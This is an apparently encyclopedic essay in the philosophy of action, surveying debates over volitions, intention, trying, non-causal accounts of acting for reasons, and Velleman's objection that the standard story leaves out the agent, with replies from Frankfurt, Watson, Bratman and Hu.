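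The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had defended a similar view from the 1960s on, when volitions were out of favour. He held that an intention to raise one's hand in ten minutes becomes the thought "I shall now raise my hand" when the time comes, and that this thought is the volition.

One of Moore's arguments for volitions is that desires and beliefs can exist without producing action. Robert Audi, in *Volition, Intention, and Responsibility* (1994), compares them to the brittleness of glass, which may have no effect for years. Some event has to make the desire and belief take effect, as in the case of the man who wanted clean teeth but did not stir, and on Moore's view that event is a volition. But Audi points out that an intention can also exist without producing action. Forming an intention is an event, whereas having one is a state, and a state that has lasted all afternoon does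 not explain why the man gets up at ten past three. Audi suggests that Moore could instead treat volitions as a kind of trying, since trying is an event and people can try to do things they think they will probably fail to do. Moore could also keep his definition and say, with Mele, that acquiring the intention starts the movement.

Moore also argues from conflict among desires. He thinks that there is always some conflict, and that saying the strongest desire prevails does not explain how a person gets past it, because this leaves out how the conflict is resolved. Someone who has made up his mind no longer experiences the conflict in the same way and does not reconsider the matter every few minutes. Without states that settle things, Moore says, we would be "Sartrean persons", for whom every question always remains open. He also uses these states to explain weakness of will, in which a person's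 desires and beliefs favour a course of action but nothing puts them into effect.

Moore's most basic argument is an answer to Wittgenstein's question of what distinguishes raising your arm from your arm merely going up. He thinks that human actions are a natural kind, a class of events that really belong together, and that volitions distinguish them from mere movements. Audi agrees that volitions could do this but finds no argument that nothing else could.

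Moore also has to explain why people so seldom notice their volitions. He answers that they did notice them while learning. A beginner at the piano attends to each finger movement, and Moore thinks it reasonable, "although far from inevitable", to suppose that the same states cause the same movements years later, when the player is no longer aware of them. Audi replies that habits may be like trenches in a waterlogged yard, which may take a shovel to dig but then drain the water without it. Gilbert Ryle, who ridiculed volitions in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), raised another problem by asking how many it takes to recite "Little Miss Muffet" backwards. Audi thinks that practice may bring a long sequence under a single volition, but this is harder for Moore to say, because his reply about the piano assumes that a skilled player still has the beginner's volitions, each directed at a small movement.

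Moore answers the problem of deviant causal chains by requiring that the volition directly cause the movement. Searle wrote the right causal route into the content of intentions, but Moore thinks that doing this for volitions would make their content more complicated than anything people seem to have in mind. He keeps the object of the volition simple, for example that one's arm rise, and applies the requirement to the causing. He sees no special problem in this, since lawyers rely on some notion of proximate cause whenever they discuss causation. He leaves what counts as direct to empirical study, case by case. His requirement excludes Davidson's climber in the same way as Brand's does, and it faces the same questions. Audi objects that the volition may itself have a deviant cause, and that unknown steps may normally come between a volition and a movement.

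### Intention, trying and feedback

If a volition is an intention to move now, it is hard to see what it adds to the proximal intentions that causal theorists already accept. In *The Intention/Volition Debate* (1992), Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele argued that intention, trying and information feedback together fill the major roles that philosophers have assigned to volition.

In their account, the intention must be proximal, that is, an intention to act now. If Benny intends today to raise his arm at noon tomorrow, that intention could make him try to raise it now only through a deviant causal chain. A proximal intention triggers his trying and then guides the movement with the help of feedback.

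Philosophers on both sides discuss a patient whom William James described in *The Principles of Psychology*, following the French physician Landry. The patient had lost all feeling in one arm. Someone asked him to close his eyes and raise it, and secretly held it down. When he opened his eyes, he was surprised to find that it had not moved. We can describe everything that happened by saying that he intended to raise his arm, tried to, and had no feedback showing that he was failing, without adding that an act of will took place without its usual effect.

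Adams and Mele make a similar point about Carl Ginet, who takes volitions to be acts by nature. Ginet requires a volition to cause the body's exertion through a standing mechanism that makes the exertion match what the person willed. If this requirement works, they say, it can be stated just as well for proximal intentions. This seems right, and it suggests that Ginet's condition, if it works, works because of the matching mechanism, whatever we call the state that triggers it.

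Jing Zhu (2004), in *Intention and Volition*, defends volitions against this argument. Moore takes a volition to be an intention, but Zhu takes it to be a distinct mental act with which a person closes the gaps between deliberating, deciding and acting. A person can intend to do something now and still not start. Zhu cites James's description of a man who lies in a warm bed on a freezing morning, tells himself that he must get up, and stays where he is. Zhu also cites psychological research on absent-minded slips, in which people do something other than what they intended, often out of habit.

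Such cases show that an intention is not always enough. Mele can accept this, since he says only that acquiring a proximal intention *normally* starts the movement. The man in bed has a strong desire to stay warm, and this desire may interfere. James's account of how the episode ends does not favour Zhu either. He says that more often than not we get up without any struggle or decision, and suddenly find that we have got up. If people need volitions only when the normal process fails, Zhu may be right that volitions exist and are distinct from intentions. But that would not be enough for Moore, whose theory places a volition before every bodily action.

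### Intentions and the movements that carry them out

Moore can accept most of what Adams and Mele say. His volitions are proximal intentions, and he could give up the word "volition" without much loss. His theory would still be distinctive in claiming that these intentions always have simple bodily motions as their objects. Michael Bratman, in *Moore on Intention and Volition* (1994), argues that they often do not.

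Bratman agrees with Moore that intentions are not reducible to desires and beliefs. His main reason is the role intentions play in planning. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday has to work out how to reach the airport and rule out options that clash with his other plans. Intentions can play this role only if they are consistent with one another and with what the person believes. A cat can act on its desires and beliefs without planning, so Bratman does not think that every action needs an intention to connect desire and belief with movement.

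Moore argued that something must connect a person's broad intentions with the small movements that carry them out, including causes that start each movement and others that monitor and correct it. Bratman agrees, and accepts that these causes may represent the movements. He calls them executive representations, and they resemble the motor representations that Chen examines. But he denies that they have to be intentions, and compares them to the early stages of vision. A straight stick half in water looks bent, so a person looking at it has a sensory representation of a bent stick, but if he knows about refraction, he does not believe that the stick is bent. In the same way, a representation that comes between an intention and a movement need not be an intention.

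Bratman supports this with the case of someone who believes his arm is paralysed, tries to raise it anyway, and succeeds. An executive representation of the arm's rising presumably helped to cause the movement. But a rational person who is sure he will fail intends at most to try. Moore replies that a person can intend to hit a target he knows he cannot hit. Bratman thinks that relaxing the demand for consistency between intentions and beliefs in this way misses the point, because executive representations need not play any part in planning.

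Bratman also raises the case of someone who reaches up to catch a ball that unexpectedly comes at him. The catch is voluntary, and the law would hold him responsible if he had punched somebody just as spontaneously. Yet it seems strained to say that he formed an intention. Bratman is unsure how to describe such cases, but he suggests that the action may be voluntary and goal-directed without being either intentional or unintentional. Moore cannot say this, because on his theory every voluntary act involves an intention.

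In the opening of *More on 'Act and Crime'* (1994), his reply to his critics, Moore promised to compare volitions with other candidates for the immediate mental cause of movement, and said that there would be no "wholesale surrender". He could perhaps have conceded Bratman's point and called volitions executive representations. They would still come last before the movement, and they might still distinguish actions from reflexes. But the argument from conflict would no longer support them, because a state that makes a finger press a key does not settle whether to play the piano or go out.

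### Audi's other triggers

Audi argues that a volition is often unnecessary even when something has to activate a person's desires and intentions. He lists six other kinds of event that can do this: perceptions; thoughts; decisions, choices and resolutions; changes in the balance between motives; the overcoming of inertia; and an attractive prospect coming to mind that the person had not previously desired.

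In his main example, Mary intends to drop a key down a stairwell to someone waiting below. The key swings from its tag, and she lets go when she first sees it hang still above the waiting hands. Seeing this sets her fingers in motion. By then she may be thinking about her work and let go automatically, and still have perfect control over letting go. In another example, a man at a newsstand looks from one magazine to another until he wants one more than the other, and he buys that one. He could break the tie by an act of will, but he can also just wait.

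These examples do not quite show that no volition occurred. Moore can say that seeing the key caused Mary to form a volition to open her fingers, and that she was too practised to notice it. Audi replies that his own account is more economical, because everyone already accepts that people have perceptions and thoughts. It is also often more informative. If we do not know why Mary dropped the key, hearing that she willed to drop it does not help. Hearing that she saw it hanging does not give us her reason either, but it tells us why that was a good moment to let go. Whether there was also a volition seems to be a question for psychology. If psychologists find something between Mary's seeing and her moving, it may be one of Bratman's executive representations and not an intention.

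Audi's objection to the argument from conflict is more damaging. Parents may want their teenage children to be both independent and obedient. They need to resolve this conflict only when they face a choice and the two desires are about equally strong, as when a daughter asks to borrow the car. Suppose one parent forms a volition to lend it and does so. We still have to ask why the parent formed that volition rather than a volition to refuse. Perhaps the parent realised that lending the car would encourage independence and also make the daughter more willing to obey the family's rules, because they would seem less burdensome. This thought would both resolve the conflict and explain the volition. Audi concludes that volitions are more often the product of such resolutions than their source, and that we cannot explain why one desire won by saying that it led to a volition.

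Moore might answer that he introduced bare intentions to explain how a matter gets settled, not why it is settled one way. This is reasonable, and Bratman also thinks that decisions settle things. But here the parent's intention to lend the car settles the matter. The volition to hold out the keys comes later, when nothing is left to resolve. So the argument supports bare intentions but not volitions.

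Audi does not deny that volitions occur. For example, a person may have to will themselves to sit still while a dentist drills. He compares the volitionist's picture of action to firing a rifle, where pulling the trigger supplies the energy and the direction of the barrel corresponds to the content of the volition. He himself compares action to the release of a compressed spring. A person's desires and intentions already contain the energy, beliefs direct it, and a small event such as the sight of a key hanging still is enough to release it. A person may need an act of will when another spring of about the same strength pushes the other way.

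## Volitions as acts in their own right

Carl Ginet, Hugh McCann and E. J. Lowe agree with Moore that people move their bodies by willing, but they take volitions to be intrinsic, not executive. On their view, a volition is already an act, whether or not any movement follows. When a woman raises her arm, she performs a complex action in which an act of will makes her arm rise.

### What makes a volition an act

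In *On Action*, Ginet (1990) holds that every action has a simple mental action at its core. In a passage reprinted on the website The Information Philosopher, he applies this to opening a door. The action begins with a volition to exert a certain force with the arm and hand. The volition causes them to exert that force, which opens the door. Ginet calls the volition simple because it does not consist of one mental event causing another.

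For Ginet, a volition is an act because of how it seems to the person who has it. It has an "actish" quality, meaning that it seems "as if I make it occur" rather than seeming to come unbidden. Silently saying "Shucks!" to oneself has the same quality, although it is not a volition to move anything. Ginet insists on the "as if" because he does not think that people cause their volitions. He says that they make their free volitions occur simply by being the subjects of them.

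McCann argues from cases in which a person tries to move and fails. Duncan (2002), reviewing McCann's *The Works of Agency*, illustrates the argument with John Wilkes Booth, who shot Lincoln by pulling a trigger and pulled the trigger by moving his finger. If something had unexpectedly bound the finger, Booth would have noticed that he was exerting himself without moving it. The exertion therefore has a better claim than the movement to be his basic action. McCann thinks willing is more basic still, and regards it as a kind of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, he holds that willing is intentional by its own nature, and that it is a spontaneous undertaking whose spontaneity we cannot explain in other terms. Ryle objected that every act of will would need another act of will before it. Philosophers who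 treat volitions as acts in their own right are not troubled by this, since they hold that a volition needs no earlier volition to be an act.

Lowe gives the person a larger causal role. According to a review of his *Personal Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks events never cause anything, because only things have causal powers. When we say that an explosion caused a bridge to collapse, we mean that a bomb caused the collapse by exploding. In the same way, a woman causes her arm to rise by willing. Lowe calls the rising an "action result", not an action. He also thinks she performs her volition rather than causing it. On his view people cause things by acting, so she would have to cause her volition by an earlier act, that act by another, and so on. Allen (2016), in *Power and Agency*, doubts that performing differs from causing, because someone who performs a dance makes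 there be a dance where there was none. Lowe could reply that the dancer does this just by dancing, without doing anything else first, and that this is all he means by performing.

The three also differ about what may cause a volition. Lowe holds that a free act of will has no cause at all, not even reasons. McCann explains deciding and willing by the content of a person's reasons, and thinks that talk of causes is out of place here. Ginet thinks a volition can have the actish quality even if earlier events made it inevitable, so an unfree volition is still an act. He denies only that free actions have such causes, or any causes of the ordinary kind. He argues that if earlier events cause an action only with some probability, whether it happens depends on luck and is not up to the person.

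Ginet accepts that someone might produce an event with the actish quality by stimulating a person's brain, even if the person had no relevant desire or intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to see such an event as an exercise of the person's agency. Ginet could say that the person acts but not freely, which is roughly what one might say of Pereboom's Plum, whose motives neuroscientists alter. But Plum reasons his way to a decision, while the person in Ginet's example has no motive at all. McCann faces the same problem if a stimulated thought could be intentional by its own nature. He then has to say that the thought is not spontaneous, but he holds that spontaneity cannot be analysed further.

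### From willing to moving

These accounts explain what a volition is, but not why we should think one occurs whenever somebody acts. H. A. Prichard claimed that all anyone ever does in acting is perform an inner act of willing. Timothy Cleveland calls this "classical volitionism" and says that its supporters relied on introspection, until Wittgenstein and Ryle apparently ended that way of arguing. More recent volitionists argue from the everyday idea of trying.

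Stuchlik (2013), in *From Volitionalism to the Dual Aspect Theory of Action*, breaks their case into three claims:

1. Whenever people act, they try or will to act.
2. People can will to move even when their bodies do not move.
3. When people succeed in moving, their willing causes the movement.

If all of these are true, every bodily action involves a volition, an event that can occur without any movement and that produces the movement when all goes well. Stuchlik uses "trying" and "willing" for the same thing, though Lowe and McCann distinguish them.

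Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby developed the usual argument that people try whenever they act. Suppose that a woman reaches for a cup that an onlooker wrongly believes is glued to the table. The onlooker can truly say that she will try to pick it up. She then picks it up easily. The onlooker's mistake made no difference to what she did, so she must have tried, and would have tried if nobody had been watching. It would be odd to *say* that she tried, but this may be only because we mention trying when we expect difficulty. Some philosophers, including K. J. Morris, are more sceptical. But trying does seem to be more widespread than intending. It is natural to say that Bratman's spontaneous catcher tried to catch the ball, even if he formed no intention to.

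The argument that people can will without moving rests on cases of people who do not know that they cannot move. Landry's patient, surprised to find that his arm had not risen, is one of them. McCann appeals to paralysed people, who he thinks do will to exert their muscles, although nothing follows. Thor Grünbaum has objected to this sort of argument, and one can suspect that such a person merely wished or intended to move and mistook this for something more. Stuchlik defends the claim by describing a volition as a continuing assent to doing something now, which he argues a person with unnoticed paralysis gives just as others do. This assent is more than a wish, since someone who knows that her arm is paralysed can still wish that it would rise. It is less clear that it is more than a proximal intention, and Stuchlik grants that on some uses of the term "intention in action" the difference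 is only verbal.

Stuchlik rejects only the claim that willing causes the movement. This claim can seem to follow from the other two. If the same willing occurs in the paralysed and the healthy, but the arm rises only in the healthy, it is natural to think that willing is a separate event that causes the rising when the nerves and muscles are in order. Grünbaum thinks the other two claims do lead to volitionism, given standard assumptions about causes and explanations, but Stuchlik doubts these assumptions. He compares an action to mitosis, the division of a cell's nucleus. The chromosomes move because the cell is undergoing mitosis, but their movement is part of mitosis rather than the effect of a separate, earlier event.

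The comparison extends to paralysis. The drug colchicine can stop a cell's chromosomes from separating after mitosis has begun. Nobody concludes that a healthy cell first completes an act of dividing, which then makes its chromosomes separate. A paralysed person's willing may likewise be an action that stopped near its beginning. Willing may still cause movement, but we cannot infer that it does from the fact that it can occur without movement.

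### The experience of moving

Stuchlik's main complaint against volitionism is that it distorts what it is like to move one's own body. A woman who raises her arm seems to herself to be raising it, not doing something inside her mind and then finding that her arm goes up. Bill Brewer complained that volitionists describe a mental event causing a biomechanical event, neither of which is in itself an active movement of the body. Lowe's view invites this complaint, since he says that the rising of her arm is a result of what she does and not an action.

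A volitionist can reply that experience is a poor guide to causal structure, since people also do not notice the signals that travel from brain to muscle. This reply works well for Moore, who thinks that practised agents are unaware of their volitions. It is harder for Ginet to use, because he relies on how willing feels to explain what makes it an act. If the feeling of making something happen is good evidence about a volition, he needs to explain why the feeling of moving an arm is not equally good evidence about the arm. He can point out that, on his view, the arm's exertion is part of the action of pushing a door, not merely a result of it. But the part of the pushing that is an act in its own right is still wholly mental.

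Stuchlik prefers a dual aspect theory, a name O'Shaughnessy used for his own view in *The Will* (1980). On this theory, the willing and the movement in a successful action belong to a single process with a psychological and a physical aspect, rather than being two events, one of which causes the other. The woman's assent to raising her arm continues as long as the arm is rising, and the rising is how her willing unfolds. Like volitionism, the theory includes an act of will that the standard story leaves out, but it does not confine that act to the mind.

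The theory has to explain what happens in paralysis, where willing cannot include a physical movement because none occurs. Stuchlik answers with a disjunctive account of volition, modelled on a view about perception. Some philosophers hold that seeing a dagger and hallucinating one are states of different kinds, even if the person cannot tell them apart. On Stuchlik's account, a volition is likewise either a process that includes the body's movement or a different kind of episode that does not. Adrian Haddock had tried to meet the complaint about experience with a disjunctive account of bodily movements, on which a movement in an action and a movement in a spasm are of different kinds. Stuchlik thinks the distinction should be drawn between volitions instead.

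The disjunctive account also helps with an objection that A. D. Smith raised against O'Shaughnessy. If an action is just a successful trying, it seems that the same event could have occurred without being an action, had the arm been paralysed, which Smith found implausible. On the disjunctive account, willing is of a different kind in the two cases, so the event in the paralysed case would not have been the same event. But Stuchlik also says that a healthy person and a paralysed person both assent to moving, and a volitionist can reply that this shared assent is what they meant by a volition. Stuchlik then needs the point about mitosis to explain why the assent should not count as the cause of the movement.

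*Acting, Willing and Trying* (1986), Cleveland's dissertation, opposes O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby with a simpler view. It identifies trying to move with the bodily movement that the agent performs, so there is no inner element to cause the movement. This fits ordinary cases well but is harder to apply to someone who tries to move an arm that stays still, since there seems to be no movement to identify with the trying.

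### Gaps in the causal chain

Another argument for volitions, which does not depend on paralysis, appeals to gaps between reasons, decisions and actions. In *Rationality in Action* (2001), Searle argued that a person's beliefs and desires do not normally necessitate a decision. Someone may know they have excellent reasons to resign and still have to decide whether to do it. Searle also found a gap between deciding and starting to act, and another between starting a long task and keeping at it. A drug addict might be an exception, if the craving leaves no alternative. Zhu's case for volitions relies on such gaps, and James's man in his warm bed illustrates the one between decision and movement. Because nothing earlier is enough to bring about the next step, the argument goes, the person must do something at each gap.

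If the argument works, it supports intrinsic volitions better than it supports Moore's. A volition that was only another link in the chain would also have a gap before it, whereas nothing further is needed to bring a person to a volition that they simply perform.

But a gap in this sense is only a place where the earlier states do not make the later one inevitable, and they may still cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers once thought that all causes necessitate their effects, so anyone who denied that our choices are inevitable had to deny that they have causes. In the twentieth century, the idea that causes can merely make their effects probable became popular. Robert Kane and others now hold that a person's reasons can cause a decision even if, until the last moment, there was a chance of deciding otherwise. Critics object that such a decision is partly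 luck, which is also why Ginet wants free actions to be uncaused. Still, the gap leaves room for an act of will without showing that there is one.

### Acting for a reason without a cause

If volitions need no cause, these philosophers must answer Davidson's Challenge. Suppose Larry wanted both a haircut and a soda, but went to the barber only for the haircut. They cannot explain this by saying that only his desire for a haircut caused him to go. Fritts says in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations* that a non-causal account has to connect people's reasons with what they actually do, not only with what they ought to do.

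Ginet's answer appeals to what a person intends while acting. In an example adapted from his, a woman has left her glasses in a room where a friend is sleeping. She wants the glasses. She would also like to wake him, because she would enjoy his company, but she knows that he needs the sleep and so also wants not to wake him. She goes in, believing that this will help her to get the glasses and help to wake him. For Ginet, the following is enough to make it true that she went in because she wanted her glasses:

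*Before going in, she wanted her glasses; and as she goes in, she remembers this desire and intends, of this very act of going in, that it help to satisfy the desire.*

She does not act on her wish to wake her friend if she has no such intention about that wish. The account does not require either desire to cause her to go in. Remembering a desire may involve causation, but the desire would then cause the memory, not the action.

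Mele objects that Ginet's conditions can hold even when the desire plays no part in causing the action. Suppose the woman intends to get the glasses by entering, but her entering is caused by her wish to wake her friend, of which she is fully aware, and not at all by her desire for the glasses. Mele and other causal theorists deny that she then acts on her desire for the glasses. Ginet can reply that she is ignorant of what caused her to enter, which is a different matter from what she intended to achieve by entering.

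The objection looks strong if we ask what she would have done had she learned at the door that her glasses were in the kitchen. If her desire for them really was idle, she might well have gone in anyway. It would then be natural to call the glasses her excuse, though she may have believed it herself, like Davidson's poisoner, who may sincerely claim the kinder motive and be wrong. Ginet could allow that people are sometimes wrong about their own intentions, so the woman may not intend what she thinks she does. But then he needs to explain what makes it true that she intends one thing and not the other, and the causal theorist already has an answer.

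A further difficulty is that the intention is about one of her own desires, whereas she might surely enter the room thinking only of her glasses. People also form intentions for reasons, so we can ask for what reason she formed this one. If Ginet answers by citing another intention, the same question arises about that one. And McCann, who sides with Ginet against Davidson, observes that a person can have an intention and fail to carry it out, so merely having it while acting is not enough.

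On McCann's account, the reason is part of what the agent decides. The woman makes her decision for the sake of her glasses if she is aware of that reason and what she decides is *to go in for the sake of her glasses*. She then needs no separate intention that accompanies the act and is carried out. But someone who accepts a job after weighing twenty considerations may accept it for most of them, and it is implausible that all of those reasons are part of what he decides. A causal theorist will also say that a desire can be part of what someone decides without having helped to cause the decision.

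Lowe answers that the reason for which people act is the one they choose to act on. In his final view, reasons for action are objective needs, not desires or beliefs. When desires and beliefs cause what someone does, as with Davidson's climber, Lowe thinks that psychological forces are driving the person, who is not acting for a reason at all. This seems too harsh on people whose desires cause them to act sensibly, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that such causes automatically exclude rationality. Choosing a reason also needs explaining. If it is a separate choice, we can ask for what reason the person made it. If it is part of the volition, Lowe's answer is close to McCann's.

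Most philosophers of action remain unpersuaded by non-causal theories. Clarke (2010), in *Because She Wanted To*, argues that Ginet's replies to his critics do not address the main problems, and Ginet has since defended his account again. Capraru, a causal theorist, argues in *Why are people often rational?* that Ginet has met Davidson's Challenge, at least on the face of it, because the concurrent intention in Ginet's account does pick out one reason from several. But this shows only that causing is not needed to pick out the reason, not that reasons do not cause actions. Capraru therefore offers a new challenge, to explain why people so often do what they have reason to do. We should expect this if desires tend to cause the actions that would satisfy them, but otherwise it looks like a remarkable coincidence.

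George Wilson, another opponent of the causal theory, had treated a similar fact as fundamental. He said that people will not even try to perform an action unless they think it might serve some aim of theirs. Capraru does not accept this as an explanation. Ginet is better placed than Wilson in one respect. He allows that desires may cause unfree actions, so he can explain the match between desire and action in those cases as a causal theorist would. The challenge is hardest for him when he says that an action is free. The woman who fetches her glasses presumably acts freely, so he has to explain why people who want their glasses go into the right room so reliably.

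## Velleman's missing agent and the replies that do without volitions

Volitionists think the standard story lacks an act of will. David Velleman also thinks it lacks something, but he looks for the missing element among the agent's motives. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he argues that the story describes only defective actions, in which a person behaves half-heartedly or without realising what he is doing, and leaves out whatever makes an action fully human.

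### The argument from the ruined friendship

Velleman states the standard story in its usual form, in which a person's reasons cause an intention, the intention causes the movement, and each cause operates normally. He objects that nobody does anything in this story, because the person is only the place where a series of events happens.

Velleman thinks that in a "full-blooded" action, a person forms an intention in the light of reasons and then carries it out by moving his body. Reasons influence the intention only by influencing the person, who then makes up his mind. In the standard story, the reasons produce the intention and the intention produces the movement, so the person neither forms the intention nor carries it out.

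A causal theorist can reply that a person's forming an intention just consists in his desire and belief causing one. On this view, complaining that the standard story never mentions the agent's participation is like complaining that a cake recipe does not list the cake. Velleman also thinks that an agent's participation probably consists in events in the agent's mind. But he denies that the events in the standard story "add up to the agent's being involved", because they can all occur when the agent is not involved.

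Velleman's first case comes from a 1971 paper by Frankfurt. An unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but the craving wins and he takes the drug. He wants the drug, believes that a syringe will supply it, forms an intention and carries it out. Yet he can intelligibly say that the force that moved him was not his own, and Frankfurt calls him a "helpless bystander", because the craving produces the intention without him. For the second job, Velleman needs a case in which an intention produces a movement without the agent. He uses a relative of Davidson's climber, an assassin whose decision to fire so unnerves him that his finger twitches on the trigger.

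Causal theorists can reply that the assassin's causal chain is deviant, and they may say the same of the addict's, since desires do not normally work by compulsion. Velleman therefore constructs a case in which the causes work normally. A man arranges to meet an old friend to settle a minor difference. As they talk, the friend's offhand remarks provoke him to answer more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution made his replies sharp. His desires caused a decision, and the decision caused the hurtful words, without nerves or compulsion. He may still think that the decision came about in him without his making it, and that his resentment, not he, was speaking.

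Velleman uses this case to argue that excluding deviance will not save the standard story. The man's motives exerted their normal force, yet he did not take part. So when he does take part in an action, he must contribute something more than the normal force of his motives. Even a successful account of "in the right way" would therefore deal with the climber but not with this man.

The argument requires every link to be in place, and the resolution is the link most open to doubt. The man's grievances might have sharpened his tone directly, as a headache might, without his ever intending to end the friendship. Velleman stipulates that there was a resolution, which is reasonable if intentions can be unconscious. But on Bratman's account, intentions settle matters and constrain a person's other plans, and this one did neither, since the man went on planning to make up with his friend. A state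 so cut off from the rest of his planning may not be an intention at all.

If we grant that the man made the resolution, his case meets the conditions added to exclude the climber. His words depend on his resolution, since he would have chosen different ones if he had resolved only to win the argument. They were also open to correction, because he could have softened his tone if he had noticed it.

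### Which objection Velleman is making

The claim that the agent disappears from the standard story can mean two things. On the passivity reading, causation by mental states never amounts to the agent doing something, even if the states are suitable and the process runs smoothly. Melden held this view. On the alienation reading, an agent may disown the motives that move him, so a story that contains only those motives does not guarantee that he takes part. Hu (2024), in *The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency*, draws nearly the same distinction. On Hu's strong reading, the objection applies to every theory on which actions consist in events causing other events. On the weak reading, the objection is only that the standard story's psychology is too thin, because it says little about how people deliberate or why causation by certain mental states counts as the person's own doing.

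Velleman's opening complaint, that the person merely provides a place for events, could have come from Melden, but the rest of Velleman's paper fits only the alienation reading. He argues from cases in which a person opposes the motives that move him or knows nothing about them. On the passivity reading, he would not need such cases, since Melden's driver, who signals a turn smoothly and for a good reason, would serve just as well. Velleman also declines to appeal to agent causation, causation by a person that cannot be reduced to causation by events within that person. He describes his problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, thinks that this search is a mistake and that we should reject the standard story instead of improving it.

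"Alienation" describes the addict better than the man who quarrels with his friend. The man was unaware of his resentment during the meeting, so he did not disown it. But his motives, like the addict's, took effect without needing his approval.

### A motive that nobody can disown

Frankfurt explained the addict's predicament by saying that people have desires about their own desires. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. When the craving moves him instead, he acts on a desire that he does not want to act on. Frankfurt called the desire that a particular desire move one to act a "second-order volition", although it is a desire and not an act of willing. A person identifies with a motive when he wants it to move him. A "wanton" does not care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt counted young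 children and nonhuman animals as wantons, and he thought that adults sometimes act wantonly too.

This suggests a simple addition to the standard story: the agent must want to be moved by the desire he acts on. The American philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only another desire, which a person may disown like any other. He suggested looking to the person's values instead. Velleman replies that people can be alienated from their values too. For example, a man who grew up believing that idleness is sinful may come to hear this conviction as his father's voice. Saying only that the man must identify with his motive would name what needs explaining without explaining it.

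Velleman concludes that the same difficulty arises for any motive a person can step back from and assess. Someone who reflects on his competing motives occupies "a position of critical detachment from those motives", and he adds to the force of those he sides with. So whatever does the reflecting and siding must be something other than the motives under review. Velleman thinks only the motive that drives the reviewing can meet this condition, and he takes this to be the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

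Suppose that the man at the meeting notices halfway through how angry he is. He wants to say something unforgivable, with a strength of, say, 5, and he also wants to keep his friend, with a strength of 3. If these were his only motives, he would act on the stronger and say the unforgivable thing. On Velleman's account, his desire to act in accordance with reasons makes him stop and consider the reasons for each course. He concludes that the friendship gives him the better reason. His desire to act in accordance with reasons then becomes a desire to act on *that* motive, and adds a strength of, say, 4 to it. His desire to keep his friend now has a strength of 7, against 5 for the other, and he apologises.

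We would ordinarily say that he thought it over and threw his weight behind the friendship. Velleman agrees, and holds that his weight was the force of this desire. At the original meeting, the man did not consider whether his resentment gave him a reason to end the friendship, so the desire had no part in what happened and nothing played the agent's role.

It is hard to see how anyone could disown this desire. If the man wonders whether he cares too much about reasons, he will look for reasons to care less, and the desire is then already driving his inquiry. He could escape it only by ceasing to deliberate, and then he would no longer be an agent who could disown anything. Velleman allows that it may be a desire to do what makes sense to oneself, rather than one explicitly about reasons. His essays collected in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* develop the related idea that action has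 a "constitutive aim", something that makes for success in action as such. He has also said that Davidson failed to distinguish being moved by a motive from responding to a reason. On this view the man's resentment moved him, but he did not respond to anything as a justification for ending the friendship.

The desire must be inescapable and also favour one motive over another, and perhaps no single desire does both. An agent may be unable to stop wanting to act for some reason or other, but this desire favours neither the insult nor the apology, since there was a reason for each. To favour the apology, the man must want to act for the *best* reason, and people can lose that desire for an evening without ceasing to be agents. Velleman could answer that anyone who weighs reasons is trying to find the better one. This is plausible while a person is deliberating, but someone may finish deliberating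 and no longer care about the result.

Weakness of will raises a related difficulty. Suppose that the man's desire to act in accordance with reasons adds only 1. The friendship then has 4 behind it, against 5, and he says the unforgivable thing although he knows better. Because his contribution went to the losing side, he seems to be in the addict's position. Yet his friend would hardly accept the excuse that he took no part in making the remark.

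Hu challenges the idea of critical detachment on which Velleman's solution rests. Hu imagines choosing between a doctorate in philosophy and law school. The thought of philosophical discussion draws the chooser towards the doctorate, then the memory of a blog post about the academic job market draws him towards law school, and he never stands apart from all his attitudes. Hu also argues that someone who did stand apart from them all would have no basis for a choice. But people can distance themselves from a particular attitude by relying on other attitudes. A dieter can step back from a desire for chocolate because he already believes that it contains too many calories.

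The argument about having no basis for a choice does not apply to Velleman, since his agent is never detached from the desire to act in accordance with reasons. But Hu's point about distancing weakens the case for positing that desire. If people assess some motives by relying on others, and may later assess those others, then every motive can come up for review at some time. Assessing motives therefore does not require one that is never reviewed.

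### Policies that speak for the agent

Bratman agrees with Velleman that the standard story does not explain how people govern themselves. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he does not think the explanation requires an attitude that the agent cannot disown. He asks instead which attitudes have the authority to speak for the agent, and his answer is a kind of plan he calls a self-governing policy. This is a standing intention about how to treat one's own desires in deliberation, in particular which of them to count as giving a reason.

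For example, a quarrelsome man might adopt a policy of never treating the wish to get even as a reason for anything. He still has the wish, and it may be strong. But when his friend provokes him, he does not weigh it against the friendship, because he has already decided that it does not count. If he lashes out anyway, he acts against a stand he has taken.

Bratman thinks that such policies speak for the man because they help to make him one person over time, by linking what he decided last year to what he does today and will do next month. The wish to get even may last as long as the policy, but it does not organise his life in this way. Bratman also requires that the man be satisfied with the policy, which means roughly that it does not conflict with his other policies of the same kind.

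The man may still change his mind, since the stand he takes "can itself be subject to reexamination and revision". Velleman might object that the man could then be alienated from his policy as easily as from a desire, for example if he had come to find it priggish and kept to it out of habit. Bratman can accept this, because he does not claim that a policy has permanent authority. If the man's other commitments count against the policy, it loses its authority. Bratman's view seems closer to ordinary life than Velleman's. People change even their firmest commitments, and it would be strange if only a commitment they could not change were really theirs.

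Bratman's proposal has more trouble explaining impulsive actions. Suppose a woman who has never thought about generosity gives her coat to a shivering stranger. She had no policy about how to treat the desire to help, yet she seems to take part in this action at least as fully as in paying her electricity bill. Velleman can say that helping made sense to her. Bratman could answer that she acted wholeheartedly but did not govern herself, and that self-government is one of several ways to be fully involved in an action.

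### Taking part badly

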